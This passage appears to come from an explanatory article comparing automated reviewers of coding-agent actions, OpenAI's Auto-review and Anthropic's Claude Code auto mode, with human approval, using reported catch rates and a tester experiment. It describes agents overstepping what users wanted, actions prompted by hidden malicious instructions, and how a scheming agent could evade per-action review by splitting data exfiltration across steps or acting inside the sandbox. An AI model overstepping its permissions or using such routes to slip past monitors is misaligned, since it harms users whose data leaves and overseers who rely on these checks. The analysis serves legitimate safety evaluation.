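Real dangerous actions are rare in OpenAI's own use, so Trębacz and colleagues used made-up cases to estimate how many Auto-review lets through. It denied 90.3% of the cases in which an agent overreached, for instance by weakening security or doing something irreversible. In another test, it denied 99.3% of actions prompted by malicious instructions hidden in material the agent read.

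These rates don't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. If all seven denials were correct and Auto-review caught real overreach 90.3% of the time, it would have missed fewer than one dangerous action in the snapshot. But real cases may be harder to recognize than made-up ones, and no one reports having checked the 713 approvals. Trębacz and colleagues also found that Auto-review approved about 99% of a sample of real requests, which they compared with users' own approvals. This shows that it seldom obstructs users, but it is weaker evidence of safety because users may have approved some of those requests without reading them.

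Auto-review also judges actions individually, and only those that cross the sandbox boundary. Suppose an agent is fixing the crash in the shop's software. At step 10, it copies customers' addresses into a log file inside the project folder, which needs no approval. At step 30, it asks to send the log to the shop's usual error-tracking service. The request looks routine unless the reviewer connects it with step 10. Someone reviewing the whole trajectory would have a better chance of noticing the problem, but only after the addresses had left the company.

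Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a request that looks harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions. In their one test that used trajectories, Auto-review succeeded on 96.1% of them, but it needed to reject only one action in each, so the score doesn't show that it can assess how the steps fit together.

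### How the model compares with the people it replaces

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar system for the company's coding agent, Claude Code. A fast first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower check then reviews whatever was flagged. The slower check reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, but it also increased the number of dangerous actions that got through.

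Anthropic tested the system on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" doesn't clearly give permission to overwrite the project's saved history.

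The reviewer model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they couldn't lead the reviewer to a bad decision, and found that adding the omitted material back made the reviewer worse at catching overreach. Without that material, though, the reviewer sometimes can't tell where the agent got a detail. For example, if the agent asks to cancel a job the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job or guessed.

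Whether missing 17% is acceptable depends on what people would do instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. The researchers replaced one of the agent's permission requests with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, but did not let the command run.

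| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. A second check by the testers would have added almost nothing, since they blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They also became less careful over a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

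This is strong evidence that people make poor reviewers when they have to approve a long series of mostly harmless requests. The testers might have been more careful with their own projects, where a mistake could have destroyed their work, but real users approve 97% of such requests too. Those users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are evidently willing to object when decisions are larger and less frequent.

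The experiment compared a person alone with a model alone, with no group in which people saw the model's warning before deciding themselves. Testers warned about the 937 commands the model blocked might have stopped most of them, or they might have clicked through the warnings too. The results therefore support replacing unaided approval, but they don't show whether replacing people works better than warning them.

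Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. An AI grader found serious harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode, counting only harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own settings and may have used them for different kinds of work.

Many users don't review every action even without auto mode. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. At OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command that starts with "python," which lets an agent run almost anything. For these users, a model that misses one dangerous action in ten is a large improvement over no check.

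In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. Outside testers have found harmful actions that auto mode fails to block, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.
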